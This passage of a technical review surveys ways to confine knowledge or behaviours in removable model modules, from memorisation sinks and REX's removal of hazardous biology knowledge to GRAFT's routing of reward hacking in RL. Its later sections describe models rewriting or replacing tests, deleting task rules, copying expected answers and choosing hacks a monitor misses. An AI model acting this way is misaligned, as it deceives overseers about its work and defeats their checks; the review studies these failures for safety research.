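The researchers next tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories could update only a reserved group of MLP neurons and all other stories could update only the rest. Even before any deletion, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. In ordinary training, the repeated stories had improved predictions on new ones, but here the remaining neurons could not learn from them.

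Deleting the reserved neurons made predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. If the right output for an ordinary story is 1 and the reserved neurons contribute 0.2, the general neurons learn to contribute 0.8. Deleting the reserved neurons then leaves the output 0.2 too low. The two groups adapted to each other through the forward pass, even though the masks kept their gradients separate. SGTM reduces this problem by training partly with its module switched off.

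A second theorem covers a linear network that meets one memorised example and then takes $N$ steps on other data with learning rate $\gamma$. After deletion, its output for an input $x$ differs from that of a network that never saw the example by at least

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\|x\|,$$

where $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs. The paper's informal version has the difference growing in proportion to $N$, but this bound peaks after about $1/\gamma$ steps and then shrinks towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, the factor in front of $c^2$ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. The proof therefore establishes that a gap exists, and the evidence that it widens comes from the experiments.

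### Tying each text to its own neurons

*Memorization Sinks* masks activations instead of gradients. In the 344-million-parameter model, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and always active, and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text's identification number seeds a random-number generator that picks 30% of the pool, so the same sinks are active every time the text appears and the others are off. All the active neurons, including the shared ones, learn from the text. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

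The shared neurons can still memorise a text, but they tend to forget it between repetitions because every other text updates them too, while fewer of those updates affect the text's own sinks. As with absorption, the shared neurons also have little left to learn once the sinks predict the text well.

The researchers prove a version of this for a single layer in which only the output weights train. One text appears $k$ times in $N$ steps, and its sinks are active for a share $p$ of the other texts. At the end, the shared neurons add at most

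$$\gamma\,[\,k(1-c_{\min})-(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min}\,]$$

to the score of the memorised next token, and the sinks add at least

$$\gamma\,[\,k(1-c_{\max})-p\,(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}\,].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest similarity between this text's activations and any other text's, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that the model can give a token. The first term in each line represents learning and the second represents forgetting, and $p$ reduces forgetting only in the sinks. With 10 repetitions, 1,000 other steps, $\epsilon=0.1$, $p=0.3$ and $c_{\min}=c_{\max}=0.05$, the shared neurons keep at most $4.5\gamma$ and the sinks keep at least $8\gamma$.

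The theorem assumes that no other text has the same next token. The second bound also needs all other texts to be about equally similar to the repeated one, because a guaranteed minimum depends on the largest similarity, not the smallest.

With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, whereas the ordinary model's loss was close to zero. Turning off the sinks had evidently removed most, but not all, of the memorised text.

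The larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with 5,000 repeated children's stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the models did at least as well as models that had seen each story once. Closing half the gap may reduce word-for-word copying, but it is weak protection for private data, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could extract the remaining memorised text.

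The method also needs to recognise repetitions of a text so that they all get the same number. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong number, but it isolated the text much less well when 50% did. In the larger tests, the number was a hash of the document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would count as a different text.

### Removing one article out of six million

Switching off the whole pool removes every memorised text at once. In the successor to that paper, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each source its own mask so that a developer can remove one source and keep the others. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer has 500 shared MLP neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of the sinks. Two articles share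 1.25 sinks on average, so their masks barely overlap even though about 75,000 articles use each sink.

Ghosal and colleagues remove an article by running the model with the mask of the most similar other article. They tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, counting a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than it gave plausible wrong answers on average. Removal sharply reduced the model's knowledge of facts found only in the removed article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged knowledge of both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

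A second test treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source and divided a collection of web text by topic into 5,000 other sources. With the books' mask off, the model had about the same loss on them as a model that had never seen them. It also resisted specially optimised prompts about as well as that model did, and fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of one post-hoc method within ten steps.

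This is strong evidence that the shared neurons hold little of the removed text, but the text is still in the weights. Anyone with the weights and the masking code could switch the mask back on. For permanent removal, Ghosal and colleagues propose setting the source's sinks to zero, though their main tests do not do this. Each article's mask covers one eightieth of the pool, so permanently deleting 80 articles would erase about 63% of the sinks and damage the knowledge of millions of other articles.

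The tests also supplied the right mask whenever the model was supposed to recall an article. A deployed model would have to select that mask based on the user's question.

More sinks per article help the model memorise. In a smaller test, the right answer was on average about as likely as the wrong ones with 50 sinks per article, and nearly six times as likely with 250. A network may fail to learn facts that are confined to a small part of it. *LACUNA* reports that its models failed to memorise personal details to a usable degree when only 1% or 2% of the weights could learn them. They succeeded when 5% could, though they memorised less well than with unrestricted training.

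Removing single articles differs from removing a domain with GRAM. Facts that appear in several articles are supposed to remain, which suits a publisher who withdraws one article. But if a developer switched off every virology article, the model would keep whatever those articles have in common. The Harry Potter test avoids this by treating all seven books as one source, but developers must choose this grouping before training. Roland and colleagues add that GRAM keeps some forget data away from the shared parameters, whereas in this method every source updates them.

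### Looking facts up instead of learning them

Zhao and colleagues move facts out of the network and into a database. They fine-tuned a language model to mark facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and collected 54.6 million of them. Each database entry links an entity and a relation to a value, such as Napoleon and birthplace to Ajaccio. In the training text, a database query and the value it returns come just before each fact. The loss excludes the returned value, so training rewards the model for writing the right query and using the result, but not for memorising the value.

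When the trained model writes a query, the program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text. A developer can edit or remove a fact by changing the database, without changing the weights.

The models had between 124 million and 382 million parameters. The table gives results for the largest, in per cent. The first test measures how many claims in a generated biography are correct. In the second, the model has to complete factual statements.

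| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| With database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

Zhao and colleagues take the drop in the last row as a sign that the facts are mostly outside the weights, though they acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in them. But without its database, the model still wrote biographies almost as accurate as those of the ordinary model, which had to memorise everything, and it completed about three quarters as many statements. Some of the answers are easy to guess, such as the profession of an Indian film star. A model trained on text with the facts deleted would show how much is guessing, but the comparison does not include one.

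A test with invented authors gives clearer evidence. The model soon predicted the returned values well when training included them in the loss, but its loss on them stayed high when training left them out. After the researchers deleted the database entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test did not distinguish the model from one never trained on those authors, and its other scores did not fall.

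### Memory fetched by topic

A database of this kind holds only facts that fit the form of entity, relation and value. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead store knowledge in extra MLP neurons that the model loads when a topic comes up. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into 16, which gave four levels with 65,536 clusters at the last. In the main experiments, each cluster in the first three levels has its own block of neurons. For each document, the model adds one block from each of these levels to a smaller network, the anchor, which is always active. The anchor trains on all the documents, while each block trains only on those in its cluster.

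An anchor with 160 million parameters loads 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. The largest anchor, with 1.4 billion parameters, loads 153 million more from a bank of 21.1 billion. For comparison, Pouransari and colleagues trained a generic block of the same size, which the model can use for any text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Anchor | Common knowledge, generic → fetched | Specific knowledge, generic → fetched |
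|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9 → 48.7 | 35.7 → 40.3 |
| 410 million | 55.5 → 56.1 | 41.8 → 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4 → 64.5 | 51.3 → 54.9 |

The fetched blocks mainly hold specific knowledge, since replacing them with generic ones hardly changes the other scores. The memory helps most with rare facts. Adding it raised the largest anchor's accuracy from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least often in the training text. In a result the researchers call preliminary, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. The anchor had trained on a trillion tokens before it had any memory, so its own weights may store some of the blocked facts.

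The researchers also attached memories to trained models with frozen weights. Detaching such a memory removes everything learned in this step and restores the original model exactly. Specific knowledge improved in all three models they tried, but common knowledge fell by more than a point in two.

Engram, a memory module from Peking University and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses short phrases as addresses. According to *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), it modernises an old technique that stores a vector for each sequence of a few consecutive tokens. A lookup takes the same time however large the table is. Since the address depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the vector early from cheaper memory. The researchers found that the best models divide their parameters between experts and the table. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram did better than an MoE of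 the same size that used the same computation per token.

DeepSeek's design is meant to improve efficiency, and it does not confine facts to the table. Each address identifies a phrase, not a source or a claim, and the experts can still learn the same facts.

### Whether reasoning needs the store

General test scores mostly did not fall in these experiments. Ghosal and colleagues' model averaged 56.0% on four tests, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on five tests of language understanding. But these tests are weak measures of difficult reasoning. In Winogrande, one of Ghosal and colleagues' four tests, a model must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The two models scored 53.0% and 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Pouransari and colleagues tested mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues leave complex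 reasoning as an open problem.

Researchers also disagree about where knowledge ends and reasoning begins. Ghosal and colleagues count PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, as general ability, while Pouransari and colleagues count it as specific knowledge. Pouransari and colleagues also put school science questions in that category, though these often need both a fact and an inference. If the fetched blocks improve scores on such questions, reasoning depends partly on what the model has stored. The published averages mix these questions with trivia, so they don't show how large that dependence is.

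A model may fail at a problem because it lacks a fact or because it can no longer reason from it. Supplying the fact in the prompt would show which is the cause. Pouransari and colleagues' six tests of common knowledge come close to this, since three of them provide a passage to read. The average score across all six barely changed without the fetched blocks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise answered questions well when given the relevant abstract. Reading comprehension, at least, seems to survive without the stored knowledge.

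Pouransari and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Jelassi and colleagues in which adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model kept improving memorisation, but reasoning levelled off if the number of parameters in use stayed the same.

Engram's results suggest a closer connection between memorised text and general skill. The paper reports that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct fixed patterns because the table supplies them, which leaves more of the network for complex reasoning. But a network trained this way may never learn to recognise those patterns by itself. Removing the table could then harm the network's reasoning even when the prompt contains every fact it needs.

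A model can also infer facts that a developer has deleted. In the Wikipedia experiment, some facts came from a single article, yet the model retrained without that article still preferred the right answer. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that it inferred them from general knowledge or a similar article. Their own model also kept these facts when they switched off the article's mask.

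## Moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

Repeating a large language model's pretraining to add a removable module would be very expensive, so developers would like to separate knowledge that existing models have already learned. Two results cast doubt on whether they can. Cloud and colleagues could not get gradient routing to work on a trained model, and EMO's rule produced less modularity when it applied only near the end of training. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (relocating into removable experts), a method that adds new experts to a trained MoE, tries to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them, and then removes them.

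### Copying experts and weakening the originals

REX counts how often the router selects each expert on target data about the hazardous subject and on general data from educational web pages. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. An expert selected for 6% of target tokens and 1% of general tokens therefore ranks above one selected for 12% and 10%. Ranking experts by their use on target data alone would mostly pick general-purpose ones. Copying several experts per layer makes sense because, as *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out, working on a single expert is not enough when several hold the knowledge.

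REX then multiplies the weights of the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for target tokens, and setting their weights to zero would severely damage the model's general abilities.

The next step is further training under rules much like SGTM's. Target text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original experts, with the new ones switched off. Both kinds of text can update the router, while attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. Jin and colleagues expect hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade because the training no longer supports it, though nothing in this step directly erases it.

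In four of the six REX experiments, however, the new experts had a learning rate of zero, so training moved no knowledge into them. They remained copies of the original experts with a little added noise. In these experiments, REX duplicated some experts, weakened the originals and trained the router to favor the duplicates.

### Two losses for the router

The first routing loss controls how much weight the new experts receive. Let $\bar z$ be their average share of the router's weight in a batch. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the loss is

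$$L_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}6\,\max(0,\;0.75-\bar z) & \text{on target data,}\\ \max(0,\;\bar z-0.02) & \text{on general data.}\end{cases}$$

If the new experts receive 60% of the weight on target text, the loss is $6\times0.15=0.9$. It reaches zero at 75%.

A low share on general text does not keep the new experts out entirely, because the router activates any expert whose score is among the eight highest, even if its weight is tiny. The second loss therefore acts on the ranking. For each general token, let $s_K$ be the eighth-highest score among the original experts and $h_{\max}$ the highest score among the new ones. The loss is the average of

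$$\max\big(0,\;0.1-(s_K-h_{\max})\big),$$

multiplied by 30. With $s_K=1.20$ and $h_{\max}=1.15$, the new expert is already outside the top eight, but the margin is only 0.05, so the router still pays a penalty.

After this training, the new experts' share of the weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across three models. On cybersecurity text, which had far less training data, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

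### What the cut removes

Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and lightly apply RMU, which scrambles activations on text the model should forget, to the remaining experts in three early layers. They can still reattach the deleted experts to recover a full version for authorised users. The table gives percentage accuracy after these steps. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

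| Model and subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, new experts attached | WMDP, new experts cut | MMLU, original → cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 → 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 → 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 → 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 → 84.1 |
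| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 → 71.9 |

In the paper's main result, shown in the first row, removing the new experts lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by less than 3. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the model without these experts scores 5.2 points lower on MMLU. More than half of that loss comes from ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, so the model also lost a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge.

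The unlearning pass produces much of the reduction in score. On Qwen3.5, cutting the experts without the pass leaves WMDP-Bio accuracy at 62.9%, and adding the pass lowers it to 32.4%. Applying the same pass to the original model, with no new experts, gives 41.6%. Copying and cutting experts therefore improves the final score by 9.2 points here, and by 1.5 to 14.9 points across the six experiments.

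Jin and colleagues take the recovery to 80.8% as evidence that the new experts hold the knowledge, since nothing else changes when they are reattached. But the model still scored 62.9% without them before the unlearning pass, so the rest of the model also held much of the knowledge. The recovery may occur partly because the attached experts let biology text bypass the scrambled layers. Reattaching the experts in only the three scrambled layers would help distinguish these explanations.

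It is also unclear how much of the cut's effect comes from weakening the original experts. Before the unlearning pass, cutting the new experts lowered WMDP by 12.8 to 18.9 points on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but by only 6.0 and 1.5 points on Gemma 4, where the originals kept the most strength. Gemma 4 also has an MLP that is always active, which could explain the smaller drops. A test on Intern-S2 shows that the two routing losses matter: WMDP-Bio after the cut was 64.3% with them and 70.2% without them. However, the test did not include a version without the weakening.

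This matters for an open release because the weakened originals stay in the model. *GRIP* (2026) warns that unlearning in an MoE can only steer the router away from the experts that hold the knowledge, and that an attacker could force those experts back on. REX's new experts are removed, so they cannot be forced on, but an attacker could try to strengthen the originals again and route biology text to them. Jin and colleagues did not test this.

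### Fine-tuning before or after the cut

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each method's model on the same 250 million tokens. This brought RMU's WMDP-Bio score on Qwen3.5 back up from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The comparison favours REX, because its model was fine-tuned with the new experts attached and they were removed again afterwards. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model can't, because they don't have the experts.

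In a control experiment closer to the downloader's situation, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cut base model without reattaching anything. The table gives WMDP accuracy after the same 250 million tokens, and the last column shows the lowest score among the unlearning baselines that had kept their general abilities.

| Model and subject | REX, cut after fine-tuning | REX, cut before fine-tuning | Lowest baseline |
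|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

REX keeps an advantage in five of the six experiments, but a much smaller one. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score by 30.6 points to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% the model scored after the cut and before the unlearning pass. On Intern-S2, the score was 64.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 64.3% between the cut and the unlearning pass. In these two cases, fine-tuning appears to have undone the unlearning pass and left the effect of the cut intact. That would be good evidence for deleting parameters instead of adjusting them, although the cut lowered the scores less than the unlearning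 pass did.

Jin and colleagues attribute the better result in the first column to the router, which sends target-related text to the new experts, so whatever the model learns from that text is removed with them. But the fine-tuning data had no life-science portions and should have contained little such text. Training may instead do little to repair the scrambled layers because the model can already handle biology with the new experts attached. Fine-tuning the released model might then repair them. The paper does not test this, because it fine-tunes the cut base model but never the post-trained model that a developer would release. It also does not fine-tune any REX model on biology text, which is what an attacker would most likely use.

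### Redirecting mislabelled data

REX assumes that the developer has a good collection of target data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer et al., 2025) studies image classifiers trained on data with wrong labels, only some of which the developer has found. Unlearning the known errors damages the classifier, and training it on the rest of the data to repair the damage teaches it the undiscovered errors again.

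REM handles this in four steps:

1. Add new channels with random weights to each layer of the trained network.
2. Unlearn the known errors in the original part, without using any other data.
3. Repair the network on all the training data with some of the new channels active. All the known errors use the same set of new channels, while every other image gets its own random set. The original part keeps unlearning the known errors.
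4. Delete the new channels.

The shared channels should become the easiest place to store the errors, including those nobody has found. This resembles absorption in gradient routing, except that the network has already learned the errors and must first unlearn them.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The corruption was random labels, labels swapped between two classes, or a visual trigger that made the network choose a particular class. The developer knew of 10% to 100% of the corrupted images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, measured against the true labels.

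| Method | Corrupted images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining without the known errors | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Unlearning step alone | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM without redirection | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Retraining is equivalent to data filtering here, and it does badly because the undiscovered errors stay in the data. REM does much better, but most of its gain over the unlearning step remains when the repair does not use the new channels. Redirection into those channels adds about 4 points, and the standard errors of the two scores are 2.1 and 1.6. The trigger test shows the mechanism more clearly. When half the triggered images were known, the original part of the network went from giving the attacker's label 99% of the time to about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, while the enlarged network could still produce that label.

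These are small image classifiers, and the aim was to restore correct answers. Removing true knowledge, such as virology, from a language model is a different problem because that knowledge is connected to the rest of biology, whereas a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data.

### Unsafe experts that stay in the model

Separate modules can also hold unsafe material that the developer wants to keep. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMoE, which trains one LoRA adapter for each category of harm, such as cybercrime, on harmful answers. It then freezes the adapters and trains a router on 800 safe, informative answers. In every layer, the router picks two adapters for each token and mixes their outputs.

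With 18 adapters on Mistral-7B, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and their average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. After fine-tuning the whole model on the same 800 answers, only about 16% of answers were safe in the four categories tested. Adapters trained on refusals made nearly every answer safe, but the answers scored only about 5 for informativeness. The harmful answers evidently supplied useful content, though Hashemzadeh and colleagues do not claim that harmless text on the same subjects would have worked worse.

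SafeMoE leaves the base model unchanged, so it does not move existing knowledge. Deleting the adapters restores the original Mistral-7B, which answered safely only 17.4% of the time, so removing the "unsafe" modules makes the model less safe. Anyone who has the weights can still get the harmful knowledge by bypassing the router. An automated attack that could only send prompts succeeded 1% of the time on one benchmark and 25% on another.

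*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that even harmless fine-tuning changed which experts an MoE used for harmful requests, and that the model complied more often when the change was larger. The paper's method, which is also called SafeMoE but is unrelated, penalises such changes. A similar penalty might help REX during post-training, when the router has to keep sending hazardous text to the removable experts.

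### Compared with separation from the start

REX requires far less training than pretraining a new model. For biology on Qwen3.5, the relocation step used 273 million tokens, whereas GRAM's 800-million-parameter models needed about 16 billion. This saving applies only to existing models, since a developer about to pretrain a model can add GRAM's modules with little extra compute. Jin and colleagues also varied the weakening factor, learning rates and unlearning settings between experiments, so each new model may need its own tuning.

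Separating knowledge from the start of training appears to be more complete. SGTM and GRAM came close to data filtering in relearning tests, while REX leaves much of the knowledge in the original experts and needs unlearning to suppress it. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since SGTM and GRAM measured loss on models of at most 5 billion parameters, while REX used multiple-choice questions on much larger models. Nobody has trained a filtered version of Qwen3.5, so its WMDP-Bio score without the hazardous texts is unknown. A filtered version might score above REX's 32.4% from general biology alone, in which case part of REX's low score would reflect damage to the model rather than the removal of hazardous knowledge.

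Separation after pretraining should be easier when the unwanted learning also happens after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* freezes pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the developer has to separate only what the two adapters learn. LoRA branching has the same advantage for new specialist subjects. Neither method can remove knowledge already in the frozen model, which REX is meant to do. So far, REX has done this for one subject at a time, with separate models for biology and cybersecurity, whereas GRAM put four removable subjects in one model.

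## Separating behaviours in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training data, so label errors can change what it learns to do, whereas mislabelling a virology paper does not change the paper. The model, called the policy, attempts a task, receives a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting the tests that a program has to pass. This tendency is harder to isolate than a subject such as virology because a developer must first recognise it in the policy's behaviour, and the policy may learn to behave well only where someone checks.

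Automated checks often supply the reward, so a model can earn reward by hacking, which means giving wrong answers that the checks accept. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose during training while its correctness fell. Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to the errors and any hacking comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. In the paper's experiments, hacking increased as the errors became more universal, but not when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Shared parameters therefore seem to spread a hack from one prompt to others.

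### Two goals on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing in a game where the developer can check only some outcomes. An agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The developer wants it to go to the diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, or after 32 steps. Each of the two squares is under oversight with a fixed probability. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the training program can detect only that it reached one of the two, not which one. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave differently on squares that are not.

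The policy has one expert for each goal. A gate gives the diamond expert a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the ghost expert the rest. A final layer turns the mixture into probabilities for the four possible moves.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either square. If the square is under oversight, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and a separate loss pushes the gate towards that expert. In all other episodes, both experts and the gate learn as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues set the gate to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert.

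They compared this agent with two others that had a single expert and no gate. The first trained on every episode, with a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek nearby ones otherwise. The second trained only on episodes with a known outcome and failed to learn the right behaviour when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained.

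At 5% oversight, the routed agent performed about as well as the other two did at 30%. Even at 1%, it learned something useful and outperformed both. The other agents improved at higher levels of oversight largely because more of the test grids were under oversight, not because the agents behaved better without it.

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent with constant access to which square it had reached, but on only a random share of episodes, equal to the oversight level. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed one, but eventually scored about 0.2 higher. The routed agent lost points by walking into ghosts on the shortest path to the diamond. Its remaining expert had learned to seek diamonds, but its reward had not trained it to avoid ghosts.

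Reliable specialisation required both routing and the gate. With a constant gate, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. With a gate but no routing, they did not specialise reliably.

The policy must still act coherently after the removal, and Cloud and colleagues caution that this does not hold in general. Coherence was easier to maintain here because each expert sees the whole grid and its output alone is enough to choose a move.

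### Routing the attempts that a monitor flags

Ward, Hu and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes a pretrained model and adds two groups of MLP neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. A monitor flags attempts in which it detects hacking.

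| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both | Forget adapter, with a doubled gradient |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| On a separate "anchor" task | Retain adapter | Retain adapter |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor task, which ideally offers no opportunity to hack, prepares the model to work without the adapter.

The monitor determines which parameters an attempt updates but never changes the reward. If flagged attempts were penalised, hacks that the monitor misses would receive more reward than those it catches, and training would favour the missed ones. GRAFT doubles the forget adapter's gradient for a similar reason. A flagged attempt updates only half of the new parameters, so without the doubling it would have less influence on the model, much as if it had received a smaller reward.

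The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two flagged answers earn 1 each, and two unflagged ones earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged answers score 0.25 and −0.75 relative to it. These add up to −0.5, so the retain adapter would learn mainly what not to do. GRAFT therefore compares all the answers with the average of the unflagged ones, 0.5, which changes the unflagged answers' relative scores to 0.5 and −0.5.

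LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than extra neurons did. Ward and colleagues explain this with an extreme case in which two adapters add unrestricted changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the same weight matrix. The model computes with $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$, so every unflagged attempt gives both adapters the same gradient. Separate neurons have their own inputs and outputs, so they can learn different things. In Roland and colleagues' GRAM, the choice of adapter made little difference, perhaps because two modules rarely learned from the same text.

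### An arithmetic game with editable tests

The main RL experiment used Qwen3-8B and a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and the code that tests it, and earns the reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Before RL, the model had already been trained on some examples of cheating, and it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts.

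Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts, and two of three training runs collapsed. Penalising flagged attempts stopped this, but the model then deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's results might have concluded that this model did not hack.

With both GRAFT adapters on, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. In a version of the game that did not allow cheating, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before RL. Training both adapters on every attempt and then deleting one left hacking at about 22%, so deletion alone was not enough.

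GRAFT also did better than inoculation prompting, which tells the model to hack during training and drops the instruction afterwards. But when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this game, reports that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing all the hacked examples from the data used to train the model before RL also kept hacking near zero, but a developer would first have to find those examples.

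The forget adapter also increased a kind of hacking that the arithmetic game did not allow. On a set of programming problems, the model with both adapters often copied the expected answers from the visible test into its program. It hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 9.9% after deleting the forget adapter and 11.5% for the original model. In four other versions with less familiar prompts, the forget adapter hardly increased hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so it had evidently learned some useful skill as well.

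### When the monitor misses a kind of hack

In the arithmetic game, the kinds of hacking the monitor could not detect never became common during GRAFT training, probably because the model had already found a hack that worked. Six toy tasks with SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, provide a stricter test because undetected hacks continued to appear in some of them. In one task, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor misses "indeed", and a model trained with penalties used that word consistently.

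GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method tested on these tasks, although models trained with penalties were often better at the intended task. Ward and colleagues used the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers as the anchor, so the retain adapter had some training against the monitor. Without anchor training, intended-task performance fell to near zero on two of the six tasks. This supports Cloud and colleagues' concern that a policy may not act coherently after the removal.

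GRAFT works only if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks also applies to undetected ones. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor could and could not detect in an addition task, the model hacked about 60% of the time after the deletion. GRAFT also fails if the model hacks on every prompt, because there are no honest attempts to reinforce. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail and monitors with simple gaps, so the results do not show how often GRAFT would be better in practice.

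### A larger model trained on recorded attempts

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks, without RL. Half of the attempts involved hacking, and a random fifth of those had labels. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to subvert each task. The GRAFT model never hacked. The original model hacked in about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

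Deleting the forget adapter leaves the original model and the retain adapter, so the retain adapter must have made the model less likely to hack than it was at the start. It may have learned to counteract the forget adapter during training and kept doing so after the deletion. Without the special prompt, most methods produced little hacking, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

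This experiment also rules out reduced exploration of new hacks as a general explanation for GRAFT's success, because the model was trained on recorded attempts and did no exploring. Absorption into the forget adapter is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, gradient size did not clearly distinguish the two adapters, although it had distinguished the module from the rest of the network in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. The forget adapter might instead make hacks so likely during training that there is little pressure on the retain adapter to learn them.

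### Supplying the unwanted trait in advance

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) rely on that last mechanism in *Inoculation Adapters*. They first train a LoRA adapter only on examples of an unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits. Since the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They deploy the model with only the second adapter.

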